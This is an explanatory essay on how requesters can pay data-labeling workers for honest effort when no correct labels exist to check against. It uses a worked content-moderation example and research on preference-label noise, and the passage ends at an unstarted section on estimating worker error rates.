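# Paying for Labels Nobody Can Check: Eliciting Honest Effort from Crowd Workers Without Ground Truth

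## What does a requester buy when nobody can check the labels?

In machine learning, a label is an answer that a person attaches to an item so that a computer model can learn from both. The item may be a photograph, a medical scan or a social network post, and the label may be a single word such as "pedestrian", "tumor" or "abusive". A company that wants software to recognize abusive posts collects many posts, pays people to label them, and trains a model to label new posts the same way. A requester, such as this company, is whoever buys the labels and decides how to pay for them. A worker is anyone who labels items for money, from an anonymous member of an online crowd to a specialist under contract.

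The correct label of an item, where one exists, is its ground truth. Requesters often lack it, either because finding it costs too much or because reasonable people disagree about the answer. They then have to get informative answers from self-interested people even though they can't base payment on whether the answers are correct. Researchers call this problem information elicitation without verification.

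Technology companies contract labeling out to firms that recruit workers through online platforms, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). One Venezuelan worker in the report earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task across five platforms. Outlier, a subsidiary of the labeling company Scale AI, lists work for specialists in biology or programming at $30 to $50 an hour. Payment by the task began with simple work like the Venezuelan worker's, but Hendrix (2026) notes in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* that gig-style terms now reach doctors and lawyers too. The requester often combines several labels for each item, for instance by majority vote, and adds the result to the training set.

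Chatbots depend on the same trade. A preference label records which of two model responses a worker thinks better. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the training material for Claude Opus 5. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe two ways to use such labels. A developer can train a second model to predict which responses people prefer and then tune the chatbot to produce responses that model scores highly, or can tune the chatbot on the labeled pairs directly. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that the people doing this work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Some of the material they read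 comes from real users. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

### Effort and honesty

The requester wants a worker to put in the effort that an accurate judgment takes and to report honestly what she concluded. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh pointed out that earlier research on collecting opinions had mostly dealt with honesty. Somebody who has bought a camera already has an opinion of it, and a website only has to get her to share it truthfully. A worker who checks images for objectionable content has no opinion until she looks, and she can declare every image clean without looking.

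A worker's signal is her private impression of an item after looking at it, and her report is the label she submits. Poor effort makes the signal less accurate, and dishonesty makes the report differ from the signal.

Either can fail without the other. Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed ten current and former raters who check the output of Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, a contractor. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reprinted her article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). One rater said that her time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of roughly 500 words each. She began to question the quality of her work. Nothing in her account suggests that she misreported her judgments, but she had less time to form them. In a survey of 160 US data workers for Communications Workers of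 America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task also said that the estimate was often too short for accurate work.

Another rater in the Guardian article described the opposite failure. When two raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference, and she said that in practice the more domineering one bullied the other into changing the answer. The rater who gave way had put in the effort, but the requester still received a label that the rater did not believe. The two labels also now agreed, which a requester could easily take as a sign of quality.

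### A moderation task with numbers

Suppose that a requester wants moderators to label posts as acceptable or abusive, and that 20 percent of the posts are abusive. Looking carefully at a post costs a worker 2 cents' worth of time and attention. Some posts are easy, and a careful worker labels 90 percent of them correctly. Others are hard because of irony, slang or missing context, and she labels 70 percent of those correctly. For simplicity, the share of abusive posts is the same among easy and hard ones, and a careful worker is equally accurate on acceptable and abusive posts.

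The requester pays 5 cents a post, whatever the label. For a batch of 1,000 posts, the table compares a careful, honest worker with one who always answers "acceptable" without looking.

| Worker | Correct labels | Abusive posts found (of 200) | Acceptable posts flagged (of 800) | Pay | Cost of looking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, easy posts | 900 | 180 | 80 | $50 | $20 | $30 |
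| Careful, hard posts | 700 | 140 | 240 | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| Always "acceptable" | 800 | 0 | 0 | $50 | $0 | $50 |

The worker who never looks comes out $20 ahead. Raising the flat rate does not help, since at 50 cents a post both workers earn ten times as much and the gap is still $20. Some people will look anyway, out of conscience or interest in the work, but the payment gives them no reason to. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, write that current annotation for language models relies on this kind of honor code or on cumbersome checks by experts, and that engineers who train on the labels usually treat them as a gold standard.

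The column of correct labels is also a poor guide to what the requester has bought. A worker who answers "acceptable" every time is right on 80 percent of posts, but those labels contain no information, and the requester could have entered them without hiring anyone. A careful worker on hard posts is right less often but still identifies 140 of the 200 abusive posts.

Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard. One party pays another to take an action that requires effort, but cannot observe whether the other takes it and so cannot pay for the action itself. The requester sees the same label, "acceptable", whether the worker studied the post for a minute or clicked straight through. Poor labels need not reflect bad character, since Liu, Wang and colleagues also name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes. Dasgupta and Ghosh observe that monitoring every worker's performance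 would take as much work as doing all the tasks oneself.

### Paying when the truth comes out later

Moral hazard is much easier to deal with when the truth eventually becomes known. If a weather forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow, both she and whoever pays her will find out whether it rained. The standard tool is a scoring rule, a formula that calculates a reward from the stated probability and the later outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected reward by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement gives her a lower expected reward.

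The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier score, is strictly proper. In the form that Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, use for a yes-or-no event, the score is

1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability that the event happens, and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a court or an appeals panel will later settle whether each post was abusive, and the requester pays 25 cents times the score. Before looking at a post, a worker knows only that 20 percent of posts are abusive, so her starting belief, or prior, is 20 percent. She then looks carefully at an easy post, and it seems abusive to her. Out of 1,000 easy posts, 260 would seem abusive to her, of which 180 are abusive and 80 are not, so her belief should rise to 180/260, or about 69 percent.

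What should she state? If her true belief is q, her expected score from stating p works out as

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The middle term does not depend on what she reports. The last term is a penalty for the distance between her report p and her belief q, and it is zero only when the two are equal. If q is 69 percent, she earns an average of 19.7 cents by reporting it honestly, 17.3 cents by claiming to be certain of abuse, and 13.6 cents by reporting the prior of 20 percent.

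The squares in the payment rule keep workers from gaining by exaggerating. If the requester instead paid 25 cents times the probability the worker gave to the outcome that occurred, which might seem fairer, a worker who honestly reported 69 percent would earn about 14.3 cents on average but could earn 17.3 by falsely claiming certainty.

Paying workers in a way that rewards honesty does not by itself make it worth their while to look at the posts. A worker who skips the post can honestly state 20 percent every time and earn 21 cents on average. Careful work on easy posts earns 23.1 cents, or 21.1 after subtracting 2 cents for effort, which is barely better than skipping them. On hard posts it earns 21.4 cents, or 19.4 after effort, so she would do better not to look. The requester can fix this by raising the payment, though on hard posts the 25 cents would have to rise above about $1.15.

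Moderators normally submit a label rather than a probability, and a simple bonus for each correct label then fails on hard posts. Out of 1,000 hard posts, a careful worker gets the impression of abuse on 380, but only 140 of those 380 are abusive. Even when a post looks abusive to her, she should therefore think it more likely acceptable than not. The bonus would lead her to answer "acceptable" on every hard post, and the requester would never learn which ones looked abusive to her.

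Liu and Chen avoid this by dividing the reward for a correct label by the prior probability of that label. A correct "acceptable" then pays 1/0.8, or 1.25 units, and a correct "abusive" pays 1/0.2, or 5 units. The worker with the doubtful hard post now expects 1.84 units from reporting "abusive" and 0.79 from reporting "acceptable", so she reports what she saw. Giving every post the same label earns 1 unit per post on average, whichever label it is. Careful and honest work earns 1.8 units on easy posts and 1.4 on hard ones. Once a unit is worth more than 5 cents, the extra reward makes looking worthwhile on both kinds of post.

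### When other workers are the only evidence

All of these payments depend on y, the settled truth, which the requester doesn't have. She does have other people's labels for the same posts, and these are very useful under the right conditions.

The usual condition is conditional independence, which means that once the true label of a post is fixed, one worker's signal gives no further information about another's. If an easy post is abusive, each of two careful workers notices with probability 90 percent, so both notice with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If it is acceptable, both wrongly see abuse 1 percent of the time. Over the whole batch, both see abuse in 17 percent of posts. Each worker sees abuse in 26 percent of posts, so if their impressions were unrelated, both would see it in 26 percent of 26 percent, or just under 7 percent. The extra agreement comes entirely from the posts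 themselves, so it is indirect evidence that both workers looked. The condition fails when workers share a source of error, for example when neither knows a piece of slang and both misread the post in the same way.

Paying workers for agreeing can penalize careful, honest work. Suppose that two workers label the same easy posts and each earns 5 cents whenever their labels match. If both always answer "acceptable", they match every time and earn the full 5 cents. If one of them starts looking carefully and reporting honestly, she answers "abusive" on 26 percent of the posts and loses the match on all of these. She also puts in effort worth 2 cents on each post, so her net gain falls from 5 cents a post to 1.7.

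Neither worker can do better by changing strategy alone, so game theorists call their pair of strategies an equilibrium. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2017) applies this definition to a worker's two choices together, how much effort to exert and whether to report honestly, and counts her gain as payment minus the cost of effort. The equilibrium in which everybody answers "acceptable" is uninformative, because the reports do not depend on the posts' content. It is also easy for the workers, since their answers always match, whereas two careful and honest workers would match on only 82 percent of easy posts and would have to put effort into examining them.

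The requester therefore has to judge each worker's answer by the answers of other workers, who all face the same 2-cent cost and can avoid it in the same way.

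## Why are ground-truth labels so often unavailable?

Ground-truth labels in crowdsourcing are often "either unavailable or too costly to obtain", as Liu and Chen put it. Sometimes a correct label exists, but the requester cannot afford it or find anyone able to supply it. In other cases nobody could supply one, because the facts are not in yet, the category has no clear boundary, or the question is a matter of taste. Paying workers for accuracy makes sense only when the question has a correct answer.

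### When checking means labeling again

Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that monitoring every worker would take as much work as doing the tasks. This is true even for very simple items. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested language models on 544 prompts that people find easy. For one prompt, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Almost anyone can do this, but the only way to check someone else's count is to count the mugs again.

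The same holds for the moderation task. A second careful look at 1,000 posts costs at least another $20 in time and attention, and the second worker is no more reliable than the first. Two careful workers disagree on 18 percent of easy posts and 42 percent of hard ones. When one answers "abusive" and the other "acceptable", the chance that the post is abusive returns to the 20 percent the requester assumed before anybody looked, because each worker is equally likely to be mistaken. A third worker would break the tie, but would add to the cost and could also be mistaken.

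### When few people can check

For specialized items, qualified people are also scarce. Humanity's Last Exam is a well-documented example. It was built to test language models rather than train them, but its labels were produced in much the same way, because experts submitted answers that few others could judge. The exam contains 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

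In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions. The team is part of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company that also develops language models. Outside specialists first judged each question, its official answer and the accompanying explanation separately. The team then had several models attempt each question repeatedly and compared their answers with the official one. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and passed a question only if they saw no problem in its wording or answer. If a faulty question looked fixable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose one or combined them.

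Only 668 questions, just over a quarter, passed unchanged. The team repaired 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. The official answers to these other questions were not all wrong. Some repaired questions were missing an assumption or had careless notation, and others had a faulty explanation. An uncertain question might be sound, but the team would have needed an outside authority or a kind of specialist it lacked to settle it. Zhai and colleagues also limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can reproduce each other's results, so the uncertain group partly reflects the limits of the audit.

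Some of the official answers were wrong, though. When Zhai and colleagues scored eight language models on the revised exam, the models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or official answer had contained an error. Part of that gain may come from the method, since reviewers' attention was drawn partly by disagreement between models and the official answer. The exam's makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now uses it in its main index and lists the original as a legacy evaluation in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

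Answer keys can be wrong even for much simpler exams. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of how well language models reason about statistics, includes a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The researchers rechecked every question on which at most one model had matched the official answer, and found that two of those answers were wrong. In one, the key had put simple random sampling and stratified sampling in the wrong order. This check takes little work, but it only finds errors where most models contradict the key, so it misses mistakes that the models share with the person who wrote the key.

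A trusted answer is still one person's report. Suppose the moderation company has an expert label some easy posts, and 90 percent of the expert's labels are correct. A careful worker who is also right 90 percent of the time will match the expert on 82 percent of the posts, as often as she matches another careful worker. Comparing her with the expert is no more informative than comparing her with a careful colleague, and it probably costs more. She also loses credit on posts that she labeled correctly and the expert got wrong.

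### When the truth comes late or never

Often, no later event confirms a medical diagnosis. When a doctor removes a small piece of breast tissue, a pathologist examines it under a microscope, and her reading is normally the diagnosis. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) had 115 US pathologists each read 60 slides, and compared their diagnoses with those of a panel of three specialists. The pathologists matched the panel in 75 percent of readings overall and 96 percent for invasive cancer, but only 48 percent for atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous.

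The panel had reached its diagnoses by discussion. When its three members first read the slides independently, they all agreed on only 75 percent of them. If a pathologist disagreed with the panel on a slide with atypia, either may have been wrong. The patient's later health doesn't settle which, because a patient with atypia may develop cancer years later or never, and neither outcome would show what the cells looked like on the day of the biopsy. Treatment also changes the outcome.

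Someone who buys such labels to train diagnostic software therefore can't use a scoring rule as a weather service does, because she never learns the correct label. She can only compare one pathologist's labels with those of other pathologists. A panel of three is more reliable than one pathologist, but three who learned the same conventions can make the same mistake.

### When the category is vague

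Two people can interpret a post the same way and still disagree about whether it is "toxic" or "abusive". One might count sarcasm as abuse when the other doesn't, or flag a slur that the other allows because the user quoted it to complain about it. For their 2017 paper *Ex Machina: Personal Attacks Seen at Scale*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had about ten crowd workers judge each of a large number of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The workers' agreement on what was a personal attack was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

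That scale, called Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for the easy agreement between workers who label nearly everything "acceptable". Cohen's kappa, a simpler measure for two workers, makes the same kind of correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two workers would match if each used the labels at the same rates as now but their answers were unrelated. On easy posts, a careful worker answers "abusive" 26 percent of the time. Two such workers would match by chance on 0.26² + 0.74², or about 62 percent of posts, but they match on 82 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.53. The table applies the same calculation to other pairs of workers in the moderation task.

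| Two workers who both | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| label easy posts carefully | 82% | 62% | 0.53 |
| label hard posts carefully | 58% | 53% | 0.11 |
| toss a coin for each post | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| always answer "acceptable" | 100% | 100% | undefined |

The workers who never look at the posts agree perfectly, but their kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The two who label hard posts honestly and carefully score only slightly higher than the coin-tossers, even though every post in this example has a correct label. A low score therefore does not show that the category is vague or that the workers are lazy.

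Guidelines and narrower questions leave less room for interpretation, but they can't cover every case. A requester can write a rule, for example that quoted slurs don't count as abuse, and ask workers to apply it even if their own idea of abuse differs. She can also split one broad question into several. The website Full Bleed describes a dataset in which professional designers judged graphic designs on nine separate criteria, because a strong layout can go with poor colors and a single label would hide the difference. Even so, the designers' agreement was only moderate.

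### When there is no single right answer

When workers label preferences, two of them may choose different chatbot responses without either making a mistake, for example because one wants a short answer and the other a thorough one. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues contrast this with image classification and write that preference annotation typically has no "true label".

Developers deal with this by modeling preferences as probabilities. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a numerical score r and assumes that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is

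e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If the two scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers response 1 is 50 percent. If response 1 scores about 1.4 points higher, it is 80 percent. The developer tries to learn this probability for each pair, and it can be thought of as the share of the population that prefers response 1. A worker's label is like one person's answer in an opinion poll. If the true split is 80 to 20, a fifth of careful, honest labels go against the majority, and two workers agree only 68 percent of the time.

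Real workers agree at about that rate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes the training of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that labelers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, even after screening and detailed instructions. Liu and colleagues cite several preference datasets with noise rates above 20 percent. "Noise" is a loaded word because it implies that the minority's labels are errors.

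If a true label does exist, agreement can reveal how accurate workers are, even when nobody knows which labels are correct. Liu and Chen use the fact that two workers match either because both are right or because both are wrong. If each is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently, they match with probability

m = p² + (1 − p)²

If workers are right more often than not, it follows that

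p = ½ + ½√(2m − 1)

The formula converts the 82 percent agreement on easy posts to an accuracy of 90 percent and the 58 percent agreement on hard posts to 70 percent, which are the accuracies the example started from. It also converts the InstructGPT labelers' 73 percent agreement to an "accuracy" of about 84 percent. But if the labelers simply have different tastes, there is no correct label, and the 84 percent only describes how unevenly their opinions divide.

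### Is disagreement information or error?

Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that looking for one correct label per item throws away useful information. In their view, when people disagree about a sentence, the sentence is often ambiguous, and a label that hides the ambiguity describes it badly. For the moderation company, a majority vote may give the same label to a post that half of careful readers find abusive and a post that none of them do. Someone who trains a chatbot has a similar reason to care whether 95 percent or 55 percent of people prefer a response.

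*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a direct look at why raters disagree. It measures how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Much of this research concerns systems that do not exist yet, so no outcome can show which proposal was better, and the team had to use human judgment as the ground truth. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field and paid them at professional rates. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

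Working alone, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and afterward a researcher agreed with the members of the other pair 49 percent of the time. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgments in which the researcher had strong confidence after talking, and that figure rests on just 65 comparisons. Because each researcher was compared with people who took no part in the conversation, a domineering partner could not have raised the figure, whereas one could have raised agreement among the Google raters who had to settle their differences.

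For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate 77 percent agreement on the resulting 92 pairs. A more common method of comparison gives 83 percent but covers only 50 of the pairs. Selecting pairs this way makes the test better, partly by leaving out close calls, but a requester who needs a label for every item can't leave them out.

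The team also recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9 percent one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion could clear up both kinds of mistake. In 23 percent the two had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and somebody would have to do the research to find out which of them, if either, was right. In 21 percent they weighted or combined qualities such as importance and novelty differently, which no experiment could settle. The rest were caused by confusing text, unclear fit with the question that had prompted the proposal, and other factors.

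A good part of the disagreement reflected real differences of opinion, which a requester would lose by treating the minority view as an error. But misreading the text still caused a sixth of the disagreements, even though the people were experienced, received professional pay, and had about 18 minutes for each group of three proposals. Workers with lower pay and tighter time limits probably misread more.

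Carelessness and differences in taste can produce the same labels. Liu and colleagues model a careless worker as someone who tosses a coin on some items and judges the rest properly. Suppose opinion on a pair of responses divides 80 to 20 and every worker reads both with care. Response 1 gets 80 percent of the votes. Now suppose every careful reader prefers response 1, but workers toss a coin 40 percent of the time. Response 1 gets 60 percent of the votes from careful reading and another 20 percent from coin tosses, for the same total of 80 percent. A requester who sees only the votes can't tell whether workers disagree or are careless, though the two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether to pay for more effort.

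Collecting more votes doesn't help, since a thousand votes would divide in the same way in both cases. A different kind of data might help, and Liu and colleagues propose checking whether a worker is consistent with herself. Someone with a settled preference should usually give the same answer when the same pair comes up again, whereas someone answering at random would repeat her answer only half the time. But a worker who always chooses the longer response without reading either one is also perfectly consistent, so consistency is good evidence against random clicking but only weak evidence of careful reading.

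### Where checking has become cheap

In some fields a machine can do the checking. A programmer can run code against a set of tests and see within seconds whether it works and gives the expected results. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies that each step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to rely on the care of the person or model who wrote it. Checking such a proof takes very little effort, even though finding it may take a great deal. Two recent examples that Kelly and colleagues mention are formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

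Some human judgment is needed even here. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. But these jobs are much smaller than checking the whole program or proof, and a requester can concentrate her money on them.

Most paid work has no such test. A computer can verify the sums in a financial memo but not whether the memo gives good advice. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts how many occupations the public tests of AI systems cover. Only 208 of 923 had even one task with at least five test questions. Mercor recruits experts for AI developers and earns money by filling such gaps, and its count includes only 29 benchmarks, so the exact number matters less than the general pattern.

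Developers have responded by paying professionals to write rubrics, which are checklists of what good work looks like on a particular task. A rubric for a legal brief might check whether it cites the controlling case and addresses the other side's main argument. A person or another model can then score a response point by point. Josh Dzieza of The Verge spoke with dozens of the people who do this work and found that some write rubrics, others grade the rubrics, and still others use them to grade chatbots. He explains that software was the exception, where models could improve by trial and error because a computer could check whether their code worked.

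The market for this kind of judgment is large. Mercor says it pays experts an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total (Fortune, 2026). The job postings Fortune looked at ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for experts in finance. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms that recruit specialists at $100 an hour or more. Mercor also pays poets $150 an hour, which its chief executive discusses in *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* (Conversations with Tyler). Journalists do this work too. According to *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (Reuters Institute), AI companies need people to judge whether a text is clear and accurate, as editors do.

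Rubrics make later grading cheaper and more uniform, since "does the brief cite the controlling case?" leaves less room for interpretation than "is the brief good?". But someone has to decide which questions to include and how much each should count. A lawyer who copies a generic checklist in ten minutes submits the same kind of document as one who thinks about the case for three hours. The requester can pay a second lawyer to review it, as the companies in Dzieza's account do, but then has to trust that the second lawyer was careful.

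What a requester can mean by a "truthful" label depends on why she lacks the ground truth:

| Why the ground truth is missing | Example | What "truthful" can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checking costs as much as labeling | Coffee mugs in a picture | The worker looked and gave the answer she found, which a careful recount would usually confirm |
| Few people can check | A graduate-level exam question | The expert worked the problem through and gave her own conclusion, which other specialists could confirm with enough time |
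| The truth comes late or never | A breast biopsy with atypia | The worker gave her real judgment of the evidence, ideally with a probability |
| The category is vague | A "toxic" comment | The worker applied the guidelines as she understood them and used her own honest reading where they left a gap |
| There is no single right answer | A choice between two chatbot responses | The worker read both and chose the one she preferred; only an estimate of how opinion divides can be right or wrong |

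## What do careless labels do to a trained model, and can statistics repair them?

A model learns whatever pattern best predicts its labels, including any pattern in the mistakes. Careful moderators mislabel one easy post in ten. If these mistakes are unrelated to what the posts contain, about 90 percent of a large set of similar abusive posts will still be labeled "abusive", and a model that learns from enough of them will reach the right answer. On hard posts the share is only 70 percent, so the model needs more examples. Getting the majority label right 99 percent of the time takes 5 labels for an easy post and 31 for a hard one. A requester can therefore partly make up for random errors by buying more labels.

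More labels don't correct systematic errors. Suppose moderators save time by flagging every post that contains a swear word and passing the rest. A model trained on their labels will learn to detect swear words, and more labels of the same kind will only make it better at that. Shortcuts often produce systematic errors. A worker who doesn't want to read two chatbot responses can pick the shorter one as easily as toss a coin.

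### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers measure the damage by reversing a known share of preference labels and training a model on the result. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with 19,852 comparisons and a small language model. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard way to tune a chatbot directly on labeled pairs. They then used a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences, to compare the tuned model's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model tuned on the unaltered labels. A win rate of 50 percent means the two are equally good. The win rate was 45.9 percent with 10 percent of the labels reversed, 41.7 percent with 20 percent reversed and 34.5 percent with 30 percent reversed.

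In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found that additional label errors do more damage when the error rate is already high. They measured each tuned model's win rate against the same model before tuning. When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, but at 50 percent, where the labels contain no information, it made the model worse.

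Gao and colleagues also concluded that the type of error mattered little compared with the rate. They tested purely random errors and two kinds that fall mostly on close calls, but none that consistently favored an irrelevant feature. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested errors of that kind in *Learning Where It Matters* by reversing labels based on response length, so that shorter responses seemed better. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the tuned model ranked the responses correctly. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels.

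| Labels reversed | DPO, random errors | DPO, length-based errors | Dr. DPO, random errors | Dr. DPO, length-based errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Reversing 10 percent of the labels based on length hurt DPO more than reversing 40 percent at random. The DPO figures for length-based errors don't fall steadily, so they are probably rough, but the gap is large. Dr. DPO performed well with random errors, but with 20 percent or more length-based errors it did worse than both ordinary DPO and chance.

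Wrong labels also do harm when a computer does the grading, as in mathematics training that rewards a model for matching an answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with incorrect answers were 8.5 to 10 percent less accurate than models trained with correct ones, and no more accurate than models rewarded just for putting their answer in a box.

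### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

Liu and colleagues cite four papers for their statement that label noise exceeds 20 percent in many preference datasets. Gao and colleagues list the same four papers in a table of noise rates, but as sources for the errors of reward models rather than people.

For two of the papers, the "noise" in the table is how often a model failed to predict the human labels, which both papers used as the standard. *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of language models from Meta, reports that its reward models for helpfulness and safety predicted the human label on 63.2 and 64.5 percent of Meta's own test pairs. The remaining 36.8 and 35.5 percent are exactly the noise rates in the table. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports an accuracy of 73.23 percent for a model that ranks summaries, so its error rate matches the table's entry of 27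 percent.

Careless labels may explain part of these failures, since no model can predict labels chosen at random. But weak models and pairs of nearly equal responses explain some of them too. Meta's safety model matched its workers' choices 94.3 percent of the time when they had marked one response as significantly better, but only 55.3 percent of the time when they had marked it as negligibly better or were unsure.

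Software that searches for suspicious labels also leaves it unclear how many are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one such tool, Cleanlab, on five preference datasets. It flagged 1.4 percent of the labels in one dataset and 47.8 percent in another, SHP. If random errors had reversed 47.8 percent of the SHP labels, even a perfect model would match only 52.2 percent of them. Yet one of the Llama 2 reward models matched 80 percent in its own test on SHP. Unless the test pairs were unusually clean, either the tool flags many correct labels or the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

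Comparing people's labels with other people's gives better evidence. Gao and colleagues cite a disagreement rate of 19 to 37 percent from a 2023 study of chatbot comparisons by Zheng and colleagues. The InstructGPT labelers fall within that range, since they agreed 73 percent of the time and disagreed 27 percent. But these figures combine carelessness with differences in taste, so the share of careless labels remains unknown.

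### Why the finished model can't expose a careless worker

Liu and colleagues explain why a requester can't judge the workers who provide preference labels by the model they helped to produce. The model's performance depends on many people's work, becomes known late, and is a noisy measure of what any one of them did. Developers also evaluate a model on dozens of metrics, which don't necessarily rise and fall together.

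In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, reversing 10 percent of the labels lowered the win rate by about 4 points. Suppose 100 workers had each supplied 1 percent of the labels, and one of them had tossed a coin every time. Half of her labels would be wrong, or 0.5 percent of the total, which would lower the win rate by about 0.2 points. But repeating the training with a different random seed typically moved the win rate by about 1 point. To detect her with reasonable confidence, the requester would have to train about 200 models with her labels and another 200 without them, then do the same for each of the other workers.

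A bonus tied to the model's performance would have the same weakness, because looking at a post still costs a worker 2 cents and her own effort barely changes the bonus.

### Can the requester clean the labels instead?

If requesters can repair labels after buying them, perhaps they don't need to reward effort. Good evidence supports this objection. Luo and colleagues developed a method that gives a comparison less weight when the partly trained model strongly contradicts its label. With 10 to 30 percent of the labels reversed, the method's win rate against ordinary DPO trained on unaltered labels stayed between 53 and 55 percent. A rival method did equally well. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed, so part of their advantage does not come from handling the errors that the researchers added.

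Similar repairs work for reward models. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that one chatbot's safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, rose from 0.665 to 0.705 with one existing correction method and to 0.727 with another. The paper's own method did better than both, but it requires a few clean labels.

These methods reduce the harm from bad labels without reliably finding them. Luo and colleagues' method flagged about 30 percent of the reversed labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others. Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can infer from one label per pair. Suppose 80 percent of people prefer one response in a pair, the requester knows this, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even the best possible test for a reversal will be wrong 20 percent of the time, because a label for the less popular response may be an honest minority opinion.

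More labels per item give statistics more to work with, and the simplest way to use them is a majority vote. If three careful workers label each easy post, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A majority vote of three labels raises accuracy from 90 to 97.2 percent and increases the price from 5 to 15 cents a post. On hard posts, three votes raise accuracy from 70 to 78.4 percent, and five raise it to 83.7 percent.

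If one of the three workers always answers "acceptable", the vote finds an abusive post only when both careful workers flag it, so it finds 162 of the 200 abusive posts instead of 194. If two of the three always answer "acceptable", it finds none.

Adding more voters may then make things worse. If half of a large pool of workers shirk, one randomly chosen worker will flag 45 percent of the abusive easy posts on average. A majority vote will flag 42.5 percent with three workers, 40.7 percent with five, and about 16 percent with 101. Adding voters lowers the detection rate on easy posts once more than 44 percent of the workers shirk, and on hard posts once more than 29 percent do.

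### Estimating each worker's error rates

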